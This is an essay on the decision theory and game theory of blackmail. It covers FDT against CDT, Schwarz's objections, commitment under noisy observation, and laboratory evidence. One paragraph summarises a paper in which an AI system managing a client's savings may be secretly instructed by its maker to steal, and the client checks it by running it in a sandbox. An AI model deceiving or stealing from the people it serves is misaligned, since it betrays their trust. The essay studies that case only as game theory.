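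Refusing blackmail seems closer to the lane case than to the toxin case. If a threat reaches the mayor despite his commitment to refuse, he loses 100 by refusing, whereas without the commitment he would have paid 10. But Gauthier also allows an agent to assess a whole policy, so she may carry out a threat at a loss if having the policy still leaves her better off than not having it. On the same test, the mayor may refuse if his policy spares him at least nine other demands of 10, because those and the 10 he would otherwise pay now add up to 100.

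Gauthier suggests that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them, but he doesn't work through a case like the mayor's. He does say that a policy of making threats can't include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, whose failure would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could ever do him good. For the same reason, it should be irrational for a victim to refuse when he would lose everything, unless his policy of refusing has already saved him from something as bad. That exception covers Parfit's man with the coconut, since dying today is still better than having died years ago.

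MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks Gauthier gave up too much. He imagines the leader of a superpower who could probably prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. She can't form that intention under Gauthier's later test, so she accepts certain disaster to avoid a small risk of something worse.

MacIntosh also finds that both versions of Gauthier's theory share the weakness Pruss saw in simply adopting a policy of refusing. Once a disposition has influenced other people, a different one is more useful, so by Gauthier's own reasoning the agent should switch, and others can foresee this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. His remedy is for the agent to change what she wants, which closely resembles an alternative to FDT that Schwarz proposes.

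### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. In his blackmail case, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting how people respond. The victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, since he can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

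A commenter named James objected that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. He is right, which makes Schwarz's case more exotic than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if she threatens fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. But Schwarz needs just one possible blackmailer who is that reliable and still makes mistakes, because an FDT agent who receives her demand will choose ruin over losing a dollar.

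*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* turns this intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If a decision-maker is certain what situation she is in and what each option will give her, she should take the option that gives her the most. Schwarz's victim is certain of both, so by this principle he should pay. FDT's defenders can reply that the principle assumes what they deny, namely that he should compare his options only within the situation he is already in. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

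A bolder reply is that the victim's choice determines whether he is threatened at all. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, nobody can both receive a threat and refuse it, so a story in which an FDT agent does worse by refusing is contradictory. Schwarz avoids the contradiction by making his blackmailer fallible.

The LessWrong user dxu, quoted by a commenter under Schwarz's post, extends the reply to fallible blackmailers. dxu argues that the description of the case leaves open whether the person facing the threat is the real victim or a hypothetical one the blackmailer is only considering. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, but if he refuses, he is very probably hypothetical, in which case the blackmailer never contacts the real victim. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He sees roughly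 what dxu means, but finds no argument that it matters to what he should choose.

Taken literally, dxu's suggestion is hard to accept. A man holding a blackmail letter might wonder whether he is a simulation, but it is much less clear how he could wonder whether he exists. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks FDT's supporters to be open about such assumptions. It suggests that many critics would agree that FDT makes sense if one might be "inside the abstract computation", and that the two sides could then debate whether that is plausible.

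If the victim might be a simulation in the ordinary sense, he doesn't need FDT to justify refusing. Suppose the mayor follows CDT and thinks he may be a simulation the crime boss is running to find out what the real mayor would do. He cares about the real mayor and assumes the real mayor would pay. If he is the simulation, refusing saves the real mayor 10, and if he is real, refusing leaves him 90 worse off than paying. So he should refuse if he is more than 90 per cent sure that he is the simulation. This argument doesn't apply if the boss predicts his choice only by asking around about his temper, because then there is no simulation he could be.

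FDT requires only subjunctive dependence between the prediction and the victim's act, so the victim need not doubt who he is. The reply that his choice settles whether he is in the situation is best understood as a vivid description of that dependence, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks only the effects of his act should count.

### Whether refusers do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents end up with more than their rivals. Schwarz isn't convinced, and their own figures for Mechanical Blackmail show why. Suppose 10,000 people would pay, 10,000 would refuse, and the blackmailer has a false alarm rate of 0.09 per cent. She writes to all the payers, who lose $10 million between them, and to about nine of the refusers, who lose $9 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine would have been $999,000 richer if he had paid.

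Schwarz agrees that comparing the groups makes sense for some purposes. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should care how often people will threaten it. But Schwarz thinks the right test of a theory of rational choice is how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove this test is the right one.

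Lifetime results also depend on the environment. Schwarz points out that someone might set out to punish FDT agents by offering them only bad options and CDT agents good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it is unfair to reward or punish agents for the decision procedure they use. Their example is a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow a theory of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They consider it fair to reward or punish agents for predictions of how they will act, because any agent can act in the way that earns the reward.

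Yudkowsky and Soares's standard example is Newcomb's Problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. A second, opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes only the opaque box and usually gets the million. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that the contents are already fixed, takes both boxes, and usually gets $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this fair because anyone can get the million by predictably taking only the opaque box.

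In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz responds with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has filled the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. People who would take one box in the original then get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz can't see why this is any less fair than the original, because in each case the predictor favors people with a certain disposition.

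Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude Newcomb's Revenge. In a passage that Schwarz quotes, they claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on nothing but her actual and counterfactual behavior "in the dilemma at hand". In Newcomb's Revenge, the outcome depends on her behavior in another dilemma. Schwarz thinks this definition of fairness is tailored to FDT. Supporters of EDT would take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better. Supporters of CDT would say that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair either, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box.

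Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, has no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is happy. One commenter objects that the two agents face different problems, since only the FDT agent's existence depends on what his own theory recommends. That is a reasonable objection to using the case to rank the theories, but it is still odd to accept a miserable life to secure a birth that has already happened.

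Someone deciding whether to be a refuser doesn't need to define fairness. If wealthy eccentrics often gave a million dollars to people who would pay a blackmailer, it would be better to be a payer. The choice therefore depends on how common such eccentrics are compared with blackmailers who choose their victims by how they expect them to respond. A commenter on Newcomb's Revenge similarly argues that people constantly reward others they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputations, so everyday cases of trust may be less like Newcomb's Problem than they seem.

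### A victim too proud to pay

Schwarz's own proposal for dealing with blackmail rests on the same thought. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers demanding hush money. If Donald exposes her, both of them suffer, and he suffers more than if he had paid. A selfish CDT agent in his place pays. But suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both suffer than submit. Refusing is then the rational choice under CDT, because it is what he most wants to do. If Stormy knows this, she leaves him alone. Schwarz concludes that vengeful CDT agents rarely face blackmail either, and that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would use CDT and make the agent care about more than itself.

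Pride has the same effect here as the robot that zaps Pruss's agent for giving in. The humiliation of submitting would have to lower the mayor's payoff by more than 90. If it would, and the crime boss knows this, she has the same reason to leave him alone as she would if he followed FDT, even if she knows no decision theory.

Pride doesn't give quite the same protection as FDT, though. Suppose the mayor's pride is worth 95 and the damage from the secret is 100. He refuses a demand for 10, because paying would lose him 105 in total, but he pays a demand for 4. A boss who knows exactly how proud he is will ask for 4. An FDT agent would refuse both demands from a boss with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, since a policy of refusing would lose only 1 on average. The mayor is safe from small demands only if his pride is worth at least as much as the damage, so it has to grow if the boss finds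 a worse secret.

Pride can also make him refuse when refusing does no good. If the boss would have threatened him whatever she expected him to do, an FDT agent in his place would pay, because a policy of refusing would not have prevented the threat. A man who values his pride at more than 90 still refuses and loses 100. He may not regret it, because he would rather be ruined than humiliated, but someone who cares only about the original losses would consider it a mistake.

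Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people motives like this. An adult who lacks them would have to acquire them, and MacIntosh's remedy for the reversion problem applies to that case. He argues that it is rational for an agent's desires to change if having different ones would better serve her present desires. The head of the superpower would come to want retaliation against an enemy she had to threaten. She would then have no reason to change back after an attack, because that would stop her from getting what she now wants. Likewise, a mayor who had become proud wouldn't want to lose his pride when the demand arrived.

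MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational agent's desires would change in this way automatically, without a pill or a hypnotist. He expects many philosophers to call this bad faith. Even someone who could change their desires like this would have to do so before the blackmailer made her forecast.

James, the commenter who raised the point about small demands, objects that changing an agent's desires blurs the distinction between its goals and its strategies. He is right that changing the desires leaves the original question open, since a proud man's refusal doesn't show what a man without pride should do. But Schwarz was asking what kind of agent does well, and for that question it doesn't matter whether the agent refuses because of its desires or its decision theory.

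### Which disagreements matter to a blackmailer

Schwarz describes one more way a rational person could end up refusing, which is to bind herself simply by resolving to refuse. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would have this ability and would use it before a predictor forecast her choice. When the time came, she would do what she had resolved to do, but in his view she would be carrying out a plan like an automaton rather than deciding.

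In the blackmail case, Schwarz's bound agent refuses without making a decision, Parfit's threat-ignorer refuses irrationally from a disposition it was rational to acquire, and Fiona refuses rationally. A crime boss who threatens any of them loses 1, and if she knows how they will respond, she has no reason to care which description is correct. To that extent the disagreement is only about the word "rational". Much of the argument about whether to judge refusers over their lifetimes or in their present situation is also about that word, because both sides accept the same figures for who gets a letter and how much they lose.

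The boss should care whether a person who thinks refusing is irrational will really refuse. Gauthier holds that a rational agent can't sincerely intend to do something that she believes she will have good reason not to do. Parfit thinks Schelling's Case shows that she can, but he grants that forming the intention may take drugs or hypnosis, and that it might be easier for someone who believed the act was rational. A victim could then benefit from believing that refusing is rational, whether or not it is. Parfit insists that this benefit would not make the belief true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody is rational unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false.

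The reversion problem matters to the boss for the same reason, since it concerns whether a refuser will still refuse when her letter arrives. The differences between pride and FDT also matter to her, because they affect how small a demand she can get away with. If her victim always does what he considers rational, and has no pride and no way to bind himself, she needs to know what he considers rational once the threat has come, because he will pay if he agrees with Schwarz.

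## How accurate the prediction must be

No crime boss predicts perfectly, so a policy of refusing helps the mayor only if her forecast meets two conditions. It must deter her from threatening him if he would refuse, and she must mistake refusers for payers so rarely that he loses less by refusing than by paying. These conditions depend on different entries in the payoff table, and a forecast can meet one without meeting the other.

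### Two thresholds

As before, the boss gains on average from a threat if the probability of payment is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). This threshold is 1 in 21 for her and 99.9 per cent in Mechanical Blackmail. The probability of payment is her estimate after weighing her evidence, so it also depends on how common payers are.

Suppose she asks a contact who knows the mayor, and the contact misjudges payers and refusers equally often, at a rate *e*. If a share *q* of people in the mayor's position would pay, and the contact says the mayor would refuse, she should put the odds of payment at *q*/(1 − *q*) times *e*/(1 − *e*). She leaves the mayor alone only if those odds are below *c*/*g*, or 1 to 20. The contact must therefore be wrong less than once in 21 times if half of such people would pay, and less than once in 181 times if nine in ten would. If half would pay and the contact is right 90 per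 cent of the time, his word lowers her estimate from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. That is still about twice the probability below which she would leave the mayor alone, so she threatens him anyway.

Threats are hard to deter when refusals cost the blackmailer little. The boss, for example, can absorb 20 refusals for every payment before she loses money. In Mechanical Blackmail, a refusal costs a thousand times what a payment brings, so a blackmailer with poor information makes no threats. If half of her potential victims would pay, she needs a source that is wrong less than once in 1,001 times to profit from threats. Better prediction therefore helps refusers when refusals cost her little, because she would otherwise threaten everyone. When refusals cost her a lot, it mainly hurts payers, whom she would otherwise leave alone.

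The mayor has his own threshold. Let *f* be the false alarm rate and *h* the probability that the boss threatens him if he is a payer. He loses *fD* on average by refusing and *hd* by paying, so refusing is the better policy when

*f*/*h* < *d*/*D*.

The limit on the false alarm rate is 10 per cent for the mayor and 0.1 per cent in Mechanical Blackmail, which is why Fiona refused at 0.09 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer threatens every payer, so *h* is 1 and only the false alarm rate matters. If a blackmailer threatens fewer payers, paying can be the better choice. If the boss threatens 5 per cent of refusers, the mayor loses 5 on average by refusing. He loses 10 on average by paying if she threatens every payer, but only 2 if she threatens 20 per cent of them.

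### Why a slightly unreliable signal can undo a commitment

These thresholds treat the number of people who would pay as fixed. But if blackmailers believe nearly everyone refuses, they will interpret their evidence differently, and victims who know this may change their plans. Economists have studied this problem in games between competing firms.

A player who commits to a move in full view of a rival often does better than if they both chose at once. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the rival sees eliminates this advantage. The result applies to pure strategies, in which nobody randomizes.

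Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's own example. Each player chooses S or C, and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader plays C, because C earns him 1 more than S whatever the follower does. She also plays C, and they get 4 each. If she can see his choice before choosing, he plays S, her best response is S, and he gets 5.

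Now suppose that she sees the wrong letter 1 per cent of the time. If she is sure that the leader plays S, she treats any C she sees as an error and still plays S. The leader can therefore switch to C without changing what she does, and get 6. So she can't expect him to play S, and the only pure equilibrium left is the one in which both play C.

The follower ignores evidence that is 99 per cent reliable, which looks perverse. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) traces this to the assumption that, in a pure equilibrium, each player already knows what the other will do. The follower therefore learns nothing from the signal, so the leader has no reason to care what it shows her.

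Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A C signal is then as likely to be a true report of C as a false report of S, so the follower cannot ignore it. She answers it with C about half the time, which is just enough to stop the leader from playing C more often. Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time.

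The game therefore has equilibria with and without commitment, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on an equilibrium, and the combination selects the one with commitment. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite simulations by Oechssler and Schlag in which players adapted by evolution or learning. Almost all of the processes they tried ended without commitment.

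### What noise does to a policy of refusing

The mayor's policy is also a first move that the boss sees imperfectly. Unlike the first mover in Bagwell's game, though, the mayor has nothing to gain by secretly abandoning his policy, because if no threat comes he gets 0 whether he planned to pay or to refuse. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove that small amounts of noise always leave at least one commitment outcome roughly intact, but their proof excludes games with coincidental ties, such as this one. Here the tie helps the mayor, and refusal survives as long as every blackmailer threatens only people she expects to gain from.

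Indiscriminate blackmailers break the tie. Suppose that a share *t* = 2 per cent of blackmailers threaten whoever they meet, and that the rest see a signal of the victim's policy that is wrong at a rate *e* = 1 per cent. Each victim commits to a policy in advance and meets one blackmailer. The payoffs are those of the mayor's example.

If selective blackmailers assume that everyone refuses, they treat any sign that a victim would pay as a false reading and leave him alone. A victim can then secretly plan to pay without attracting more threats. If he meets an indiscriminate blackmailer, he loses 10 instead of 100, so his average loss falls from 2 to 0.2. Every other victim can work this out too, so universal refusal breaks down.

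If selective blackmailers assume that everyone pays, they also dismiss signs of refusal and threaten everyone. A lone refuser would lose 100 instead of 10, so nobody refuses. "Threaten and pay" is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. The mayor does no better than when he couldn't bind himself at all, even though he can now bind himself perfectly and the boss can predict his choice with 99 per cent accuracy.

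There is also a mixed equilibrium like van Damme and Hurkens's. Selective blackmailers must be indifferent about threatening someone who looks like a payer, and victims must be indifferent between the two policies. The first requirement is that *q*(1 − *e*)*g* = (1 − *q*)*ec*, because what blackmailers gain from the payers they identify has to equal what they lose on refusers they misread. The second is that *d* times a payer's chance of receiving a threat equals *D* times a refuser's chance. Solving the two equations gives:

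- Victims plan to pay with probability *ec*/(*ec* + (1 − *e*)*g*), about 0.05 per cent.
- Selective blackmailers threaten apparent payers with probability *t*(*D* − *d*)/((1 − *t*)((1 − *e*)*d* − *eD*)), about 21 per cent.

The figures can equally describe a population in which each victim has a fixed plan, with about one in 2,000 planning to pay and the rest planning to refuse. Out of 200,000 victims, about 100 would pay and look like payers. About 2,000 others would refuse but look like payers because of the 1 per cent error. So about 1 in 21 apparent payers would really pay, which is the boss's threshold.

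The mayor's threshold is also met exactly. A payer receives a threat about 22 per cent of the time and a refuser about 2.2 per cent. The refuser loses ten times as much to each threat, so both lose 2.2 on average. In the "threaten and pay" equilibrium, victims lose 10. With perfect signals, a refuser would still lose 2 to indiscriminate blackmailers, so the noise adds only 0.2.

As in Bagwell's example, there is a third equilibrium. In it, about 83 per cent of victims plan to pay, selective blackmailers threaten every apparent payer and about 7 per cent of apparent refusers, and the average loss is 9.9. The same payoffs and signals can therefore lead to losses of 2.2, 9.9 or 10. The loss a victim faces depends on what blackmailers expect of people in general, which one victim can do little to change.

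### People who would pay whatever happened

Universal refusal collapses only if blackmailers are certain that everyone refuses. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that anyone is ever that certain about another person. They argue that even a little doubt about the first mover's rationality, preferences or beliefs gives the second mover a reason to look at the signal, and that commitment can then regain its value. They draw partly on Maggi, who found that commitment can keep its value when the signal is noisy, even in pure strategies, if the first mover knows something relevant about himself that the second mover doesn't.

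This argument fits blackmail well, since some people would surely pay whatever policy they had meant to follow. Suppose a fixed share of victims always pay and everyone else refuses. If that share is above 0.05 per cent, more than 1 in 21 apparent payers will pay, so selective blackmailers threaten all apparent payers. Planning to pay in secret would then cost a victim 9.9 on average, while refusing costs him 3.0. Universal refusal among the others is therefore a stable outcome, and nobody has to randomize.

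A few victims who are certain to pay protect those who refuse, because they give blackmailers a reason to distinguish payers from refusers. But once more than about 83 per cent of victims are certain to pay, even someone who looks like a refuser has a better than 1 in 21 chance of paying, which is enough for selective blackmailers to threaten everybody.

The collapse also requires that a victim can change his plan without changing what blackmailers expect. This is reasonable if blackmailers base their expectations on experience with other people, but less so if the boss expects a refusal because she has followed the victim's own reasoning to its conclusion. Carl, who follows CDT, would treat the boss's expectation as fixed and secretly plan to pay. Fiona, who follows FDT, would treat it as depending on her own decision procedure, so she sticks to refusing and loses 2 on average.

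### How many indiscriminate blackmailers a refuser can afford

Even perfect prediction doesn't protect a refuser from blackmailers who ignore it. If signals are never wrong, a refuser receives threats only from indiscriminate blackmailers, so *f* equals *t*. A payer receives a threat from every blackmailer, so *h* is 1. Refusing is then better only while *t* is below *d*/*D*. If more than one in ten blackmailers is indiscriminate, the mayor loses more than 10 on average by refusing, so he should plan to pay even though the boss can read him perfectly. In Mechanical Blackmail, the limit is one in a thousand.

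Errors lower the limit further. If selective blackmailers threaten every apparent payer and nobody else, these are the largest shares at which the mayor does at least as well by refusing:

| Signals that are wrong | Largest share of indiscriminate blackmailers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 9.1% (1 in 11) | 0% |

A refuser loses 100 whether the blackmailer misread him or never tried to predict him, so the more common one problem is, the less of the other can be tolerated. Above these limits there is no equilibrium like the one with a 2.2 loss, because selective blackmailers could threaten every apparent payer and victims would still prefer to pay.

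### Testing Bagwell's result in a laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested whether people behave as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts. They recruited 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin and put 40 in each of three treatments, 20 as first movers and 20 as second movers. The game had the same structure as Bagwell's example, with payoffs in German marks. A first mover who committed himself got 4.80 if the second mover went along with it and 1.60 if she didn't. A first mover who didn't commit himself got 6.40 if she acted as though he had and 3.20 if she didn't.

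In one treatment the second mover saw the first mover's choice. In the others, he wrote his choice on a sticker inside an envelope and a draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the message on the outside would be true. It was false 1 per cent of the time in one treatment and 10 per cent in the other. The students played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice, and learned the true choices after each round. These are the numbers of first movers, out of 20, who committed themselves:

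| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, nobody commits in the two noisy treatments. Behaviour in the first round with 10 per cent noise partly fitted this prediction, but the students moved away from it as they gained experience. With 1 per cent noise, nearly everyone was committing by the end, more than in the treatment with no noise. Huck and Müller attribute the difference to boredom, because students who had understood the simpler, noiseless game by the second round began trying something different.

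Huck and Müller then ran another session with 10 per cent noise, 11 first movers and ten rounds. Only 3 first movers committed themselves in the first round, but 10 did in the second and 9 in each of the last three. The mixed equilibrium predicts 90 per cent, or about 10 of the 11. Huck and Müller couldn't reject that prediction statistically, but with so few players, only a large discrepancy would have allowed them to.

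The second movers' behavior explains the result. In the pure equilibrium, they ignore the message and never go along with a commitment. But they defied only 16 of the 212 commitments reported to them, or 7.5 per cent. When they could see the choice directly, they defied 10.4 per cent of commitments. They mostly believed the message, and the first movers learned they could rely on this.

If the blackmailer takes signals at face value and is seldom wrong, the mayor also does better by refusing. With 2 per cent of blackmailers indiscriminate and 1 per cent noise, he would lose 3.0 by refusing and 9.9 by paying. With 10 per cent noise, he would lose 11.8 by refusing and 9.0 by paying, so he should plan to pay, even though the students did well to commit themselves at that level. The difference arises because the mayor risks losing 100 to save 10, whereas a student risked losing 3.20 marks to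 gain 1.60. If second movers believe what they see, commitment is worthwhile in the students' game while fewer than a quarter of signals are wrong, but the mayor can tolerate only about 7 per cent.

The experiment also favored commitment more than most blackmail would. The second movers knew the exact error rate and were judging a choice already made and written down, whereas blackmailers have to judge what their target would do in a situation the target may never have faced.

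### When looking costs something

The blackmailer may also have to spend money or effort to learn the victim's policy. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests in which two rivals, such as lobby groups, spend money to win a prize. The second can pay a small fee to see exactly how much the first has spent. They found that even the smallest fee destroys the value of moving first. If the second group can already work out what the first will spend, it won't pay the fee. The first group then can't influence the second, so it spends what it would have spent if both had moved at once.

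Mixed strategies don't preserve commitment in these contests. Checking is worthwhile only if the first group varies its spending, but one particular amount is always best for that group, so it chooses that amount. Morgan and Várdy contrast this with choices from a short list of options, such as paying or refusing, for which Várdy showed in 2004 that commitment survives in a mixed equilibrium if the fee for checking is low enough. Morgan and Várdy's experiments from the same year, as summarized by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, fit this pattern: first movers kept their advantage when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high.

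Commitment in contests may be less fragile under different assumptions. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) lets the second player choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Morgan and Várdy themselves report in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

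*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes what happens when one player can pay to find out exactly what another will do. In its main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system is honest, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each, but Bobble may have instructed it to steal everything. For $7,000, Alice can run the system's code in a sandbox to find out which it will do. If Bobble were always honest, she would have no reason to check, and Bobble could then steal safely. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice checks five times in six and Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, which makes her expected loss from not checking equal to the $7,000 price of a check.

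The same reasoning applies to a blackmailer who can pay *k* to learn a victim's policy for certain. In the equilibrium with the most refusal, a share *k*/*g* of victims plan to pay, which makes her expected gain from investigating equal to its cost. If *k* is 0.1, that is one victim in 200. If 2 per cent of blackmailers are indiscriminate, the selective ones investigate about 18 per cent of the people they meet, and victims lose 2 on average. If investigating became cheaper, fewer victims would plan to pay, but blackmailers would not investigate more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is typical of such games. Except at certain breakpoints, a change in the cost of checking affects how the player being checked behaves, but not how often the other player checks.

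But this information is worth at most 1 to a boss who would otherwise threaten, because that is the most she can lose on a threat. The exact limit is *gc*/(*g* + *c*), or about 0.95. If investigating costs more than that, she never does it, and "threaten and pay" is the only equilibrium left. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail would pay up to $999 to investigate, nearly her whole demand. So the blackmailers who lose least when a threat fails, and who would need the most convincing that a victim would refuse, also have the least reason to find out.

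A victim can avoid this problem by making his policy hard to miss, as the mayor did when he livestreamed his hypnosis. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that commitment keeps its value if the second mover sees the first mover's choice whether or not she wants to, and that she needn't see it every time. In their example of two competing firms, the leader keeps his full advantage in a pure equilibrium if the follower sees his choice at least 75 per cent of the time and sees nothing otherwise. On the mayor's figures, it is enough for about 18 per cent of selective blackmailers to learn his true policy, because a secret plan to pay would then attract enough threats to cancel what it saves. The others needn't learn anything, as long as they expect him to refuse.

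## How an adversary can come to know an agent's policy

A policy that is hard to miss protects the mayor only if he will really follow it. When he livestreamed his hypnosis, he announced that he would refuse, acquired a policy of refusing, made himself unable to change it, and gave the crime boss a way to check. Each of these steps can happen without the next:

- The mayor announces that he never pays blackmailers, but he privately plans to pay.
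- He sincerely plans to refuse, but nothing stops him from changing his mind when the demand arrives.
- A hypnotist has made him unable to pay, but the session was private, so the boss takes him for an ordinary politician.

In the last case he would have been better off without the hypnotist, because the boss threatens him as she would anyone else and he loses 100 instead of 10. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions a commitment that was nearly as private. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built a nuclear control system that could retaliate on sensor readings alone, but it hardly mentioned this to outsiders.

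### Why an announcement proves little

The mayor does best if he looks like a refuser but is ready to pay. Payers therefore have good reason to announce that they will refuse, and they lose nothing by doing so. If half of the people in the mayor's position would pay, his announcement deters the boss only if refusers are more than 20 times as likely as payers to make one.

The mayor could try to convince the boss by, for example, destroying something he values at 11. A payer who expected only one blackmailer wouldn't do this, because paying her would cost him only 10. So the boss can believe the gesture, and a man whom the hypnotist has already bound should make it, since it saves him 100. But it gives nobody a reason to become a refuser, because refusing would then cost more than paying. The mayor needs evidence that costs a refuser little to produce but would cost a payer a lot.

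### Reading character

The mayor's character is one source of such evidence, if it is hard to disguise. Gauthier's defense of trustworthiness relied on people being "translucent", meaning others can see their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. A blackmailer could more easily predict a city council that must vote on her demand in public than a mayor who can decide alone.

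Gauthier compared people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return with people who exploit others whenever they can. Cooperators do better only if there are enough of them and they are good enough at telling the two types apart. Suppose a person gets 3 by exploiting a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does and 0 if exploited. If half the population are cooperators, they do better only if two cooperators recognize each other more than three times as often as an exploiter fools a cooperator. If only a quarter are cooperators, the ratio must be more than five.

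*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that cooperators come out ahead only if their chance of making agreements is large enough to make up for the times when others exploit them. Gauthier had once argued that any chance at all was enough. The paper adds that the players must have common knowledge of how well each can detect dispositions. In blackmail, if the mayor doesn't realize how well the boss reads people, he sees no point in becoming a refuser.

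Blackmail is simpler in one respect, because only the blackmailer has to read anyone. The mayor needn't recognize what type of person she is.

Even a small chance that others can see his intentions may be enough to keep an agent who says he will refuse blackmail from secretly planning to pay. *Translucent Players* (2016) models people who each assign some probability to others seeing what they intend. If 2 per cent of blackmailers are indiscriminate, an 18 per cent chance that a selective one would notice a secret plan to pay is enough to deter the agent from making one.

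Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may work only for one person entering a population that follows fixed rules. The argument doesn't show what rational people should do when they all choose their dispositions strategically. A victim facing blackmailers with settled habits is in the first, simpler situation. If blackmailers and victims adapt to each other, they may settle into any of several equilibria, including one in which every victim pays.

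People can also fake their character. A payer can cultivate a reputation for a bad temper, and a mild-mannered refuser may look like a payer. Even a boss who reads the mayor's present intention correctly has to judge whether the mayor will carry it out. The encyclopedia entry raises this question about transparent players in general. It presents as more promising the philosopher Peter Danielson's approach, which treats a strategy as a fixed algorithm that defines a kind of player. A human victim can come closer to following a fixed algorithm by giving someone or something else control over payment.

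### Taking the decision out of the victim's hands

The mayor could give his lawyer sole control of his money, with instructions never to pay a blackmailer. The boss can read the instructions, but she can't tell whether the mayor will telephone the lawyer and change them. The instructions would be more credible if the lawyer had her own reason to refuse, such as a bonus she loses if any money leaves the account. Economists call giving the decision to someone with different incentives strategic delegation. Leskelä's example is a manager whose job is to keep a company in the market regardless of profit, and who therefore responds differently to a rival's threats. Delegation still leaves a credibility problem, because the rival has to believe that the manager really has those incentives.

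An adversary can predict a simple device more easily than a lawyer. If the mayor's bank account can't make transfers for a year, the boss only needs to understand the lock. But Leskelä warns that such devices are inflexible, and that unusual weather has set off false alarms in nuclear warning systems. The owner of a simple device can also prepare a way around it. Before locking his account, the mayor could have left some cash with his sister and asked her to pay any blackmailer. The boss therefore also needs to know about everyone who might pay on the mayor's behalf.

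People can bind themselves with contracts that others can inspect. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. Competitors can read the promise, and customers have an interest in enforcing it. The paper also treats ordinary legal contracts as conditional commitments, since each side agrees to do its part if the other does.

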